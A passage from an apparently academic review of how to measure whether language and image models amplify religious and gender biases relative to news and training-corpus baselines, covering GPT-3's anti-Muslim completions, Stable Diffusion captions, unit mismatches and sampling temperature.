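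The project also records occupations, so it could serve as a press baseline for the associations between gender and work discussed in earlier sections. Women were 25% of the lawyers and judges in print and broadcast news. Macharia and colleagues compare this with a survey of 11 countries in which women were 47% of lawyers. Women are therefore a much smaller share of lawyers in the news than in the profession, although the two figures cover different countries and the news figure includes judges.

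But women's 25% share of lawyers in the news is almost the same as their share of everyone in the news. The odds that a lawyer in the news is a woman are 0.95 times the odds for people in the news generally, so the news under-represents women among lawyers without linking law in particular to men. For politicians, 19% of whom were women, the odds ratio is 0.67. For people whom the news identified only as homemakers or parents, 73% of whom were women, it is 7.7. A model trained on such news could reproduce the shortage of women lawyers without learning a stereotype about law.

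Macharia and colleagues call the news an amplifier of gender inequality, partly because measures of equality in society do not explain 65% to 75% of the variation between countries' scores for equality in the news. This is another loose use of the word, because unexplained variation between countries does not measure how far the news exaggerates inequality within any of them. The comparison of lawyers in the news with lawyers at work is much closer to a test of amplification.

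### People and articles

The monitoring project counts people, while Bleich and van der Veen count articles, and the two units can produce very different results for the same newspaper. If every article in a newspaper quotes three men and one woman, women make up 25% of the people quoted but appear in 100% of the articles.

Counting people also ties a description to the person it describes. In the monitoring project, 10% of the women and 5% of the men appeared as victims, and a coder had to judge each of them to be one. Counting articles that contain an extremism word doesn't show whom the word describes. An article that mentions a Muslim shopkeeper in one paragraph and a terrorist of no stated religion in another still adds to the 48%.

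Even when the unit is people, it matters which group a percentage is taken from. Women in the news were twice as likely as men to be victims, but there were so many more men that men would still make up about 59% of all victims. A researcher who asks a model to invent victims should compare the share who are men with that 59%, while one who asks it to write about women should compare the share who are victims with the 10% of women in the news who were victims.

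### From a press study to a reference distribution

Bleich and van der Veen's percentages yield two reference distributions. One is each religion's share of the roughly 181,000 articles with an extremism word, a total found by multiplying each percentage by the number of articles. The other gives every religion the same weight, so that only the percentages matter.

| Share of extremism articles | Catholics | Jews | Hindus | Muslims |
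|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by number of articles | 12% | 23% | 3% | 63% |
| Equal weight for each religion | 6% | 18% | 25% | 51% |

The share for Hindus is 3% in the upper row and 25% in the lower, because newspapers seldom mention Hindus but often use an extremism word when they do. The upper row is the right baseline when a model writes about extremism and chooses which religion to mention. The lower row is the right one when the researcher names every religion equally often and looks for violence in the output.

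Tone can serve as a baseline too. The researcher would score the model's text with the same eight lexica, subtract the same newspaper mean and divide by the same standard deviation. This works best for texts as long as the articles, which average about 930 words. In a 20-word completion, a single "killed" makes up a twentieth of the text, so individual scores would vary widely.

### "Two Muslims walked into a"

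The best-known finding on religion and violence in a language model comes from *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021). Abubakar Abid told Vox in *AI's Islamophobia problem* (2021) that he and his colleagues were only trying to see whether GPT-3 could tell jokes. In the resulting study, they gave the model the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times and counted 66 of the continuations as violent (95% interval 56% to 75%).

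They sampled at a temperature of 1 without excluding any words, so the output followed the model's own probabilities and the result did not come from decoding that favoured the most likely words. A continuation counted as violent if it contained any of 26 words or phrases, such as "shooting", "bomb", "kill" and "terrorist". Abid and colleagues had compiled the list by reading 100 of GPT-3's completions.

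In another test, the model completed the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" with "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. No single stereotyped noun came up as often for any other religious group. The closest example reported was "money" for "Jewish", at 5%.

The rates for other religions are less certain than the 66% for Muslims. Abid and colleagues show them in a chart and state only one in the text, 13% to 15% for Christians. Stanford HAI's *Rooting Out Anti-Muslim Bias in Popular Language Model GPT-3* (2021), an article from the authors' own institute, gives 20% for Christians and Sikhs and less than 10% for Jews, Buddhists and atheists. The discrepancy barely affects the finding that Muslims stood out, but it visibly changes the odds ratios.

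### The same figures on four scales

Now compare GPT-3 with the newspapers. The model's rate for Muslims is 66%, and the newspapers' is 48%, so by this measure the model is well above the press. To see whether it also distinguishes more sharply between religions, take Christians in the model at 15% and Catholics in the newspapers at 6%. The odds ratios are

model: (66/34) / (15/85) = 11.0

press: (48/52) / (6/94) = 14.5

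so the newspapers separate the two religions more sharply than the model does.

| Scale | GPT-3, Muslims and Christians | Newspapers, Muslims and Catholics | Higher in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for Muslims | 66% | 48% | GPT-3 |
| Difference between the rates | 51 points | 42 points | GPT-3 |
| One rate divided by the other | 4.4 | 8.0 | Newspapers |
| Odds ratio | 11.0 | 14.5 | Newspapers |

Whether GPT-3 amplifies the newspapers' bias depends on the scale. Its violence rate is higher than the newspapers' extremism rate for both religions, and for Christians the difference is small in percentage points but large relative to the newspapers' rate. Using 13% as GPT-3's rate for Christians would raise its odds ratio to 13.0, and using 20% would lower it to 7.8, but neither would change the last column.

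The sample is also too small to show whether the model's odds ratio differs from the newspapers'. With 100 completions per religion, the 95% interval for the model's odds ratio of 11.0 runs from about 5.5 to 22, which includes the newspapers' 14.5.

Comparing Muslims with Jews instead of with Christians and Catholics changes the result, and GPT-3 is then higher than the newspapers on all four scales. The newspapers' odds ratio between Muslims and Jews is 4.5. GPT-3's is at least 17 if Stanford HAI is right that the rate for Jews was below 10%, and even at exactly 10% the interval would start at 8. Newspapers mention extremism fairly often in articles that name Jews, perhaps because many of these articles are about Israel and also name Muslims, whereas the model was given only one religion at a time.

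A researcher could therefore make GPT-3 appear to exaggerate the press's bias against Muslims by comparing them with Jews, or show the opposite by comparing them with Christians and reporting the odds ratio.

### Why none of this settles amplification

The word list used for GPT-3 measures violence, while the newspaper list measures extremism, and "terrorist" is almost the only word on both. A story about a bank robbery with two deaths would count only under the first list, and a profile of a radical preacher who never hurt anyone would count only under the second.

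Abid and colleagues' list also seems to catch harmless text. They counted words "in part or whole", and the list includes "ax", "stab" and "shot". If the program matched parts of words, it would have counted "relax" and "establish" as violent. It would also have counted one of their published examples, from a version of the prompt meant to reduce violence, in which two Muslims order shots of vodka in a bar.

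A violent word also doesn't show who committed the violence. In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) read the violent completions of a later GPT-3 model and found that in 27% the people named in the prompt were not the perpetrators. If the same was true of the original model, 48% of its completions (0.73 × 66%) would describe violence by Muslims. The newspaper figure is also 48%, but it still includes articles in which Muslims are victims or bystanders, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

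Length matters as well. A long article has many more chances to contain a given word than a short completion does. Suppose a completion has 50 words, and suppose extremism words were scattered at random through the newspapers. The share of 50-word passages with such a word would then be

1 − (1 − P)^(50/930)

where P is the share of whole articles that contain one. For Muslims, 48% of articles becomes 3.5% of passages, and for Catholics 6% becomes 0.3%. The level has collapsed, and the odds ratio has fallen from 14.5 to 10.7, slightly below the model's 11.0. Real articles repeat such words, so the true shares of passages would be higher. But the example shows that switching to odds ratios does not remove the problem of mismatched units.

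Many jokes begin with the prompt's phrase "walked into a", but a news report of a shooting might also begin that way. Stanford HAI quotes a completion in which two Muslims walk into a Texas cartoon contest and open fire, and lists it among several violent responses that the model invented. It closely resembles a real attack in May 2015, when two gunmen opened fire outside a contest for cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas. The phrase, and perhaps even the number two, may have made the model more likely to produce this kind of report. The low rate for Christians shows that the phrase alone does not produce violence two-thirds of the time, but the model may continue it as a joke for some groups and as a crime report for others.

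Small additions to the prompt changed the result by more than the gap between GPT-3 and the newspapers. Abid and colleagues put a sentence such as "Muslims are hard-working" before the prompt. Across 50 positive adjectives, the share of violent completions fell from 66% to 46%, and with the six most effective adjectives it fell to 20%. "Calm" had little effect, while "luxurious" worked well because it turned the story towards money. The 66% therefore measures how GPT-3 continues one particular opening, not everything it would write about Muslims.

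Finally, news was only part of GPT-3's training text, so some of the difference between GPT-3 and the press may come from a difference between the press and that text. Abid and colleagues attribute the association to pretraining, which is very plausible, since a base model has no other source. But they did not measure how strong the association was in the training text, so their result is equally compatible with GPT-3 having copied, strengthened or weakened it.

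### Later models

Hemmatian and Varshney repeated the experiment on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had post-trained with human ratings to make it less toxic. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a measure after seeing the results. They also used a stricter test of violence, counting a completion only if the person in the prompt committed a crime. Across 600 prompts that named a religion, 3% of the completions about Muslims met this test, and none of those about Christians or Hindus did.

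Measured in levels, the association had nearly disappeared, with five violent completions for Muslims and none for Christians. It is unclear whether the association also shrank when measured as an odds ratio, because the zero count makes the ratio infinite. Assuming 200 prompts per religion, adding half a completion to each count, a common correction, gives a ratio of about 11, the same as for the original GPT-3, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to about 200. Hemmatian and Varshney call this a floor effect, meaning that differences between religions are hard to detect when there is so little violence of any kind.

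Replacing the religion with invented names common among its followers, such as Ayman Elamin, produced more violent completions. In 480 such prompts there were 18 violent completions for Muslim names, 8 for Christian names and 4 for Hindu names. If the prompts were evenly divided, the Muslim rate was 11%, and the odds ratio with Christian names was 2.4. Post-training had apparently reduced violent completions for the word "Muslim" more than for names that imply it. Names of Muslim celebrities led to fewer violent completions than ordinary names, perhaps because the model had learned other things about these people.

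The kind of violence differed more than the amount. Across all the experiments, bombs appeared in eight completions and terrorism in 13, all about Muslims. Armed robbery appeared in four completions about Muslims, three about Christians and three about Hindus. Searching these texts for Bleich and van der Veen's five stems would show a very strong association with Muslims, while searching for robbery would show almost none.

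Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) added ChatGPT in a follow-up, *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*. When the prompt named the religion, ChatGPT's bias was many times stronger than InstructGPT's, though still weaker than the original GPT-3's. They attribute part of the remaining difference from GPT-3 to their stricter test of violence. When the prompt used common names instead, ChatGPT and InstructGPT were similarly biased. The researchers conclude that continued development had undone some of the earlier improvement. That is possible, but they could not trace the change to a particular step because they could not see how OpenAI had trained either model.

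The direction of the bias can reverse in tasks other than storytelling. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) adapted the test to loan applications, using Muslim names and religious labels with GPT-3.5-turbo, a later OpenAI model. It reports a pattern that favoured Muslim and Buddhist applicants, and suggests that the different task or fairness training for financial decisions may be responsible. Loan decisions are hard to compare with a press baseline because newspapers do not publish approval rates by religion.

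*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) is the newest attempt to update the original experiment, but it has no findings to compare yet because, as Mohammad and Sheikh state, the numerical results in their draft are placeholders. They designed 1,200 prompts, including a version of "walks into", and changed only the religion within each set. The design puts recent news about conflict before some prompts and neutral news before others, and compares how often the model then writes about violence. This would show how strongly news affects a model at the moment of use, separately from what the model learned in training.

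### The comparison that would settle it

A real test needs a base model whose pretraining corpus can be searched, such as OLMo with Dolma. The researcher would search the corpus for sentences in which someone identified by religion walks into, enters or arrives at a place, and would keep the 50 words that follow. The researcher would then prompt the model with the same opening words and have it generate 50 words at a temperature of 1. Each corpus passage would be counted as many times as it appeared in training.

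The same people, or the same program, would then judge both sets of texts by one definition, for example that the person named in the opening commits a violent crime. They should not know which texts came from the model. It would also help to hide the religion, so that a coder's own associations cannot affect the result. For Muslims and Christians, the change in the association would be

log OR(model) − log OR(corpus)

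where OR is the odds ratio for violence between the two religions. If the association in the corpus already runs towards Muslims, a positive result is amplification, a result near zero is copying, and a negative result means that the model has weakened the link. The researcher should choose this scale before seeing the data, and report the change in the plain rates beside it, since the GPT-3 example shows how easily the two can disagree.

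The test would have to be much larger than the original. Suppose the true odds ratios were 11.0 in the model and 14.5 in the corpus, with the rates used above. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researcher would need roughly 3,600 texts for each religion from each source, or 36 times as many as Abid and colleagues generated per group. A model can easily generate that many completions, but even a corpus of trillions of words may not contain 3,600 suitable sentences about Muslims walking into places.

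Newspaper data would still be useful in this design. The researcher could label the corpus passages that come from news sites and measure the association separately in news and in everything else. If the model's association matched the one in the news passages but was stronger than the one in the corpus as a whole, news would have influenced the model out of proportion to its share of the training text. A comparison with newspapers alone would have missed this amplification.

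## Matching the prompt to the text the model learned from

A count over a training corpus averages over every kind of passage that mentions an occupation, from job advertisements to obituaries. A prompt gives the model only one context, as "Two Muslims walked into a" did with GPT-3. If women's share of an occupation's mentions differs between contexts, a model that has learned every context correctly can still differ from the corpus average.

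In symbols, women's share of occupation o in the corpus is

s(o) = Σ P(c | o) × s(o, c)

where c is a context, P(c | o) is the proportion of the occupation's passages that belong to it, and s(o, c) is women's share within it. A prompt measures s(o, c) for a single c. Suppose 60% of the captions on pictures of engineers state the engineer's gender, and 35% of the engineers in those pictures are women. The other 40% of captions leave gender out, and only 10% of their engineers are women. Women are then 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 10% = 25% of all the engineers. A model that receives the prompt "a photo of an engineer" should draw women 10% of the time, but a comparison with the overall average would report 15 points of amplification.

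### Stable Diffusion and its captions

Seshadri and colleagues found this problem in Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web pictures. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 random training pictures whose captions named the occupation and generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]". They kept only pictures with a single face and used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to label the person as a man or a woman. When seven people checked 200 of the pictures, CLIP's labels matched the majority's on 98%.

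The first estimate of amplification, measured as the change in distance from an even split, was 12.57 percentage points. But 59.5% of the captions stated gender, through a pronoun, a first name or a word such as "woman", and none of the prompts did. Captions tended to state gender when it was unusual for the job. Among mechanics, 68% of the women had a caption that stated their gender, compared with 30% of the men. Women were 17.6% of all the mechanics in the training pictures, so these figures imply that they were about 9% of the mechanics whose captions didn't state gender.

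Seshadri and colleagues then made the two sides more alike in several ways.

| Comparison | Amplification, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that do not state gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions as prompts, only those that do not state gender | 2.05 |

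To find similar captions, they converted captions and prompts into sentence embeddings and took the 500 closest captions for each occupation. This helped with words that have several meanings. Random captions for "president" included the presidents of a charity and a business association, while the closest captions were mostly about heads of state, which the model also mostly drew.

The 2.05 in the table is more informative than the 0.68 because the model had to supply the gender itself. When a caption says that the mechanic is a woman, the model only has to follow it, and it did so 98.41% of the time. Rewording the captions changed the 0.68 only to 0.69 and the 2.05 to 2.49, so the model was not simply recalling exact captions. Most of the apparent amplification came from the mismatch between captions and prompts, but a small part did not, since both original figures differed significantly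 from zero.

The averages exclude occupations in which the majority gender differed between the training pictures and the generated ones. This happened with all four prompts for nine occupations. Women were 52.6% of the painters in the training pictures and, on average, 17.5% of those in the generated ones. Some of the remaining differences may come from the part of Stable Diffusion that processes the prompt, which its developers took from CLIP. CLIP's training data is not public.

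The choice of prompt could change whether bias appeared to be amplified, reduced or reversed. Women were 29.2% of attorneys in the training pictures but 9.4% of those generated with "portrait photo" in the prompt, which counts as 19.8 points of amplification. With "photo of the face" they were 42.8%, a 13.6-point reduction in bias, and with "at work" they were 65.1%, which reverses the bias toward women.

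None of this makes the skewed pictures harmless, because people who type short prompts still get them, whatever their cause.

### From pictures to text

Writers of ordinary text are more likely to write "female mechanic" than "male mechanic", and prompts for language models tend to be vague. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) reports a similar effect of vagueness in about 150,000 children's stories from five models. Prompts that included stereotypical traits led to less gender bias than neutral prompts, whichever gender the traits were associated with. The study did not compare the stories with a corpus, so it supports only the point about prompts.

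The caption filter cannot be applied directly to text. An image model receives a caption and produces a picture, so a researcher can discard captions that state gender and still see the gender in the picture. In text, the words that reveal gender are part of the passage, so discarding every passage that contains them would leave nothing to count. The closest equivalent is to keep passages in which nothing before a given pronoun reveals the worker's gender, then compare that pronoun with the model's prediction.

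Even a passage with no gendered words can contain hints about gender. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested 124 stereotypically gendered concepts by putting a sentence such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" before a question about the person's gender. These sentences moved every model towards the stereotyped answer. When the person only walked past the store, 81% of the effect remained on average. Two sets of passages can therefore differ in their hints about gender even after a researcher has removed every "she" and "woman".

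In *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) replaced the usual short templates with prompts adapted from Wikipedia sentences. In four sizes of GPT-2, the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was 0.14 to 0.18 with templates and 0.04 to 0.06 with the longer prompts. Most of the template gap had little to do with occupations, since replacing the occupation with "person" left 56% to 77% of it, depending on the model.

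However, the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" also depends on how likely any pronoun is at that point. In the same study, the difference was 0.006 after "wanted that" and 0.132 after "slept because", although "he" was about twice as likely as "she" in both cases. Dividing the probability of "he" by the combined probability of the two pronouns avoids this problem. Some of the advantage of natural sentences may have the same explanation, because many of them ended in "where", which need not be followed by a pronoun. The Wikipedia prompts were also mostly definitions of occupations, which is again a single context.

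Text that comes before the prompt can also change a model's answers. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, asked five models to choose "he" or "she" for people such as a mechanic who has finished a customer's repair. In four of the models, the choices correlated with people's ratings of how female each role is. They then added an earlier sentence with a pronoun for the customer. This pronoun gave no information about the mechanic, but most of the correlations disappeared, and in most models it became the best predictor of the mechanic's pronoun.

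Kumar and colleagues treat this as a failure of the models, but a test of amplification must also consider whether the corpus has the same pattern. If people mentioned in neighbouring sentences often share a gender, as they would in reports on men's football, a model that repeats the earlier pronoun may be copying its training text. Either way, most sentences in a corpus follow other sentences, so a prompt that stands alone is unlike most of the text the model learned from.

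### Words in the corpus, whole texts in the output

Mismatched units can create amplification even when the contexts match. Suppose 70% of the gendered words near an occupation are male, both in the corpus and in a model's output. The researcher counts single words in the corpus but whole texts in the output, and counts a text only if all its gendered words agree. If each text has three gendered words that are independent of one another, then

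all male: 0.7³ = 0.343

all female: 0.3³ = 0.027

and the remaining 63% of the texts are mixed and drop out. The male share among the counted texts is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 93%, which is 23 points above the corpus share with no amplification at all.

For a male share p and k independent words, the measured share is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

This raises the odds to the power k, so switching to odds ratios makes the problem worse. With three words, an odds ratio of 16 between two occupations would become 4,096.

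The effect is much smaller in real text because the gendered words in a text often refer to the same person. A story about one engineer may contain "he" five times, and those five words are not independent. If all the gendered words in every text referred to one person, the male share of texts would be 70%, the same as the male share of words. If that held for half the texts and the words in the other half were independent, the share would be 76%. If it held for 80% of the texts, the share would be 72%. Those errors of two to six points are still as large as many reported amplifications. *How far can bias go?* counts words in the corpus but whole texts in the output, so its results may contain this error.

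Measuring the training text and the model's output in different units can also hide amplification. Suppose 60 training texts about men contain four gendered words each, and 40 about women contain two each. Men then account for 75% of the gendered words but 60% of the texts. If the training text is measured by words and the output by texts, a model that reproduced the training text exactly would seem to have weakened the association with men by 15 percentage points.

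### Outputs that drop out

Many studies discard outputs that reveal no gender. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) show how much this can matter. They had six models complete a story about a talking animal, then compared the stories set at a river with 1,327 stories people had written from nearly the same prompt.

| | Neutral | Male | Female | Male share of gendered stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
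| Models | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 92% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

Here "neutral" covers stories that call the animal "it" or only repeat its name. Compared with people, the models wrote about a fifth fewer male characters and about four-fifths fewer female ones, so their stories look much more male once the neutral ones are excluded. A study would miss the fall in male characters if it reported only the last column of the table, and the larger fall in female ones if it reported only the male column. The human stories came from readers of a data journalism site, so they are a human baseline and not a sample of any training corpus.

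A method can also drop outputs because it fails to recognise gender. Of the stories for which Gadhia and colleagues specified the character's gender, 15.9% were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns. Counting pronouns would have missed these stories, so the researchers used a classifier. If a model wrote in the first person more often for women than for men, a pronoun count would understate women's share.

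Refusals have no counterpart in a corpus. Suppose an assistant would write a violent story in response to 20 of 100 prompts about each of two religions, but refuses 10 of those 20 for one religion. After the researcher discards the refusals, the rate is 10 out of 90, or 11%, for that religion and 20% for the other. The difference comes entirely from the refusals. A study should report how many outputs were neutral, mixed or refusals for each group, and check whether the result changes when these outputs are included in the total.

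Forcing the model to choose between "he" and "she" avoids most missing answers, but the order in which the prompt lists the pronouns can then influence the choice, and ordinary text contains no such list. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, this order generally predicted the choice in stand-alone prompts better than the stereotype did.

### Questions, sentence openings and the right training text

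Because base models follow instructions poorly, *How far can bias go?* gave its base model unfinished statements and its assistants questions. Any difference between them could come from post-training, the form of the prompt, or both. Gadhia and colleagues reduced this problem by giving every version of OLMo 3 nearly the same description of the task. The description ended with the opening words of a story for the base model and was written as an instruction for the others. Giving the assistants the base model's prompt too would be a further check, since they can usually continue ordinary text.

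Gadhia and colleagues labelled the gender of workers mentioned in users' instructions in the fine-tuning data. Supervised fine-tuning normally trains a model to produce the responses, so the skew towards men they found may not describe the text the model learned to write. To test whether the assistant amplifies associations in the fine-tuning data, a researcher would give it instructions from those data and compare its answers with the original responses.

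They also used one classifier for the fine-tuning data and another for the stories. If a classifier gives the wrong gender in a proportion e of cases, for men and women alike, a true share p becomes

e + (1 − 2e)p

If an occupation is 90% female, a classifier with a 6% error rate would measure it as 85% female, and one with a 15% error rate would measure it as 78% female. Using the more accurate classifier on the model's output and the less accurate one on the training text would add seven points of false amplification.

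The prompt should also match the training text in length and genre. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) cites earlier research that found no significant correlation between standard bias measures and measures taken from longer, realistic tasks, including bedtime stories. Counts from a corpus of mostly short news items may be a poor reference for such stories.

### Language and period

A model that has learned from several languages may have different associations in each. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) compared Llama 2, which learned mainly from English, with Latxa, a version with further training on Basque. Basque has no grammatical gender, so the researchers expected Latxa to link jobs with gender less strongly, but with the United States as the setting, Latxa's recommendations were up to four times as far from an even split as Llama 2's. The researchers acknowledge that the prompts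 were in English and that Latxa had started from an English-trained model, so the result does not show what the model learned from Basque text.

In some languages, a gender-neutral prompt may not exist. A French prompt about a nurse usually has to use "infirmier" or "infirmière", which reveals the gender the model is meant to predict. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (2023) wrote out masculine and feminine forms of each occupation for its templates. Anyone measuring bias in the corpus would then have to count the same forms and decide how to treat masculine nouns that refer to people in general.

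The period of the text can matter just as much. Suppose half of a corpus's passages about doctors come from old novels, in which 5% of the doctors are women, and half from recent web pages, in which 45% are. A prompt that mentions a smartphone should produce about 45% women, and one that mentions a telegram about 5%. Compared with the corpus average of 25%, the model would seem to have weakened the bias in the first case and amplified it in the second, although it had copied both periods correctly.

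### A matched test

The most direct way to match contexts is to take the prompts from the corpus. The researcher draws random passages that mention an occupation, in proportion to how often each appeared in training, and finds the first word that reveals the worker's gender. If that word is "he" or "she", the researcher cuts the passage just before it and gives the model everything up to the cut, including the earlier sentences. The average difference between model and corpus is then

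(1/n) × Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)

where n is the number of passages, qᵢ is the model's probability of "she" divided by its combined probability of "she" and "he" in passage i, and yᵢ is 1 if the original word was "she" and 0 if it was "he". Because the contexts are identical on both sides, their mixture cannot create a gap. Reading the probabilities directly also removes the effect of temperature. If "she" follows in 20% of the passages about engineers and the model's average is 15%, the model has amplified the link with men by five points in those contexts.

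Someone still has to check that the pronoun refers to the engineer, though programs can help. Finkley and colleagues used one to link pronouns to the animals in their stories, and it scored 0.95 out of 1 against 200 stories labelled by hand. However, short stories with few characters are easier to process than most web pages.

For longer output, the researcher can compare the model's whole continuations with those in the training text, as in the test proposed earlier for religion and violence. The researcher would use the same classifier and the same rule for mixed and neutral texts on both sets.

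Held-out text, which comes from the same sources but was not used in training, allows two further checks. First, the researcher can remove any copies of training text from it and use the rest for prompts, which shows whether the result depends on memorised passages. Second, the researcher can measure the held-out text as if a model had written it. In the example with three independent words, human passages counted by the rule for outputs would show the same false rise from 70% to 93%. If held-out text appears to amplify a bias by six points and the model's output by eight, only the two-point difference can count as evidence about the model.

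When the training corpus is secret, human writing from the same prompts can serve as a weaker control. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) pairs stories by Reddit users with stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same prompts. Both sets linked female protagonists more with appearance and less with intellect than male protagonists. Without the human stories, a reader might have thought the model had added that pattern.

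## What training and sampling add to the data

If a comparison uses the same contexts, units and counting rules for the corpus and the model's output, any gap too large for chance must come from training or decoding. In theory, neither has to create a gap. Suppose a model has learned the exact probability of every next word in its corpus, and a program draws each word with that probability by sampling at a temperature of 1. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so every text is as likely in the output as in the corpus. Shares, co-occurrence counts and odds ratios therefore match too, apart from sampling error.

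Real models fall short of this, and the training objective does little to correct small errors. In the earlier example, "she" follows "the nurse said that" 80% of the time. A model that gives "she" a probability of 80% has an average penalty of 0.500, compared with 0.509 at 85% and 0.507 at 75%. An error of five points in either direction therefore raises the penalty by less than 2%, though exaggerating the stereotype raises it slightly more than understating it does. A trained model could easily be a few points off in either direction.

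### How temperature strengthens an association

Decoding can create amplification even in a perfect model. At temperature T, the program draws word i with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the word, and the sum runs over all the words it could write. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the formula squares every probability. If the model gives "he" 70% and "she" 30%, the share of "he" becomes

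0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 84%

As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the likeliest word, and "he" appears every time.

| Share in the corpus | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 | Likeliest word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to T raises the odds of one word over another to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, an odds ratio of 16 between two occupations becomes 256. Many systems also discard unlikely words before sampling. If a system keeps only the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability, and "she" has 92%, then "she" is the only word left, even at a temperature of 1.

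The table covers a single context, and an average over several contexts can move in the opposite direction. Suppose men are 70% of the engineers in a corpus because half the contexts always have "he" and the other half have it 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the first half stays at 100% and the second falls to 31%, so the average falls to 65%. If the model always picks the most likely word, the average falls to 50%. Low temperatures always strengthen the lean within a context, but their effect on the overall share depends on how the contexts differ.

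Testing a model at a temperature of 1 measures what it has learned, but users see what it produces at a product's usual settings. If a study reports results only at those settings, readers can't tell whether a remedy should change the training or the decoding.

### What changes amplification in image classifiers

The most controlled evidence on training comes from image classification. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* used datasets of small pictures and randomly labeled half the classes positive and half negative. The researchers then created two artificial groups by inverting some pictures, as in a photographic negative. They controlled the bias exactly by inverting a fraction 1/2 − ε of the positive pictures and 1/2 + ε of the negative ones. With ε at 0.3, 80% of the ordinary pictures and 20% of the inverted ones were positive.

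They measured amplification with the group-to-task version of the directional formula, usually averaging over 20 trained networks. The highest possible value is 0.5 − ε, which is 0.2 in this example, because a share of 80% can rise only to 100%. Most of the results are curves rather than single figures, but the directions are clear:

- With no bias in the data, there was no amplification. It generally grew with the bias, then shrank again when the data were so biased that little room remained.
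- Amplification was lowest in networks of medium capacity. It was higher in networks that were very small or heavily restricted, and also in the largest and least restricted ones.
- Amplification was strongest early in training and declined as accuracy improved. It then rose slightly whenever the researchers reduced the size of the training updates.
- Overconfidence, meaning that a network is right less often than its stated probabilities imply, had only a weak link with amplification. Both increased together in high-capacity networks, but in low-capacity ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose.

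Accuracy kept improving with depth and width even where amplification was rising again, so a more accurate model does not always amplify less. Weight decay, a restriction that keeps parameters small, gave the best accuracy at 0.00019 and the least amplification at 0.00052. A developer may therefore have to give up a little accuracy to reduce amplification. To find the setting that reduces amplification most, the developer also needs to know which group each example belongs to.

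The researchers propose that a network relies on whatever is easiest to detect. Inversion is much easier to recognise than the object in a picture, so a small or barely trained network uses it as a shortcut. To test this, they had the network recognise inversion instead and used the objects to define the groups. Early in training, the network now weakened the bias instead of amplifying it. They also blended two pictures, one showing the group and one the class. The bias weakened when the group picture was faint, and amplification grew steadily once the group picture was more visible than the class picture.

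However, the shortcut produces amplification only because the researchers counted the network's top guess. If a network can detect only inversion and learns that 80% of ordinary pictures are positive, its top guess for every ordinary picture is "positive", and the share rises from 80% to 100%. If it instead drew its answers at random from its probabilities, the share would stay at 80%. Counting top guesses corresponds to having a language model always write the most likely word, so the results for small networks provide little evidence about language models sampled at a temperature of 1. Top guesses are not the whole explanation, though, because Jia and colleagues also found some amplification in the probabilities themselves, as an earlier section described.

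The shortcut could still matter for language. A first name or pronoun is usually easier to pick up than the details that make someone a good candidate for a job, so a language model asked to choose the best candidate might rely on gender. But the experiments had only two classes and two artificial groups, and the networks went through their data 500 times, compared with about one and a half times for the Pythia models trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. The researchers list language modelling among the areas that need separate study.

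### Generated text against training text

Bordia and Bowman trained three language models, each on a small corpus, and had each generate about a million words. They sampled every word according to the model's probabilities, so decoding gave the most likely words no extra weight. These results are for the plain models and use a window of ten words on each side.

| Corpus | Average size of bias scores, training text | Average size, generated text | Slope |
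|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

In all three cases, the generated text was less biased on average than the model's training text. A second version of the measure, which gives nearby words more weight, gives the same result. The slopes and the spread of the scores imply correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between a word's score in the training text and its score in the output, which means the associations of many words changed.

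Yet Bordia and Bowman describe their results on amplification as mixed, and they list 120 words whose bias grew. In the model trained on CNN/Daily Mail, the score of "crying" rose from 0.28 to 0.70, towards women, and that of "leadership" fell from −0.25 to −0.74, towards men. The listed words are selected examples, and some of their scores seem to rest on very few occurrences. In the output of the WikiText-2 model, "Boston", "Edward", "Henry", "idea" and "university" all score exactly −1.06, and five other words share a score of 0.88. The formula would give these repeated values for ratios of small whole numbers, such as seven male words to one female word for −1.06 and one to one for 0.88. With counts that small, chance alone could produce such a list.

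These models were also weak. One passage about a prisoner begins "his legs and allegedly killed himself by suspicious points". A model that loses track of who a passage is about will often put the wrong pronoun near a word, which weakens associations. The results show that training a language model does not automatically amplify bias, but a model that writes coherently might behave differently.

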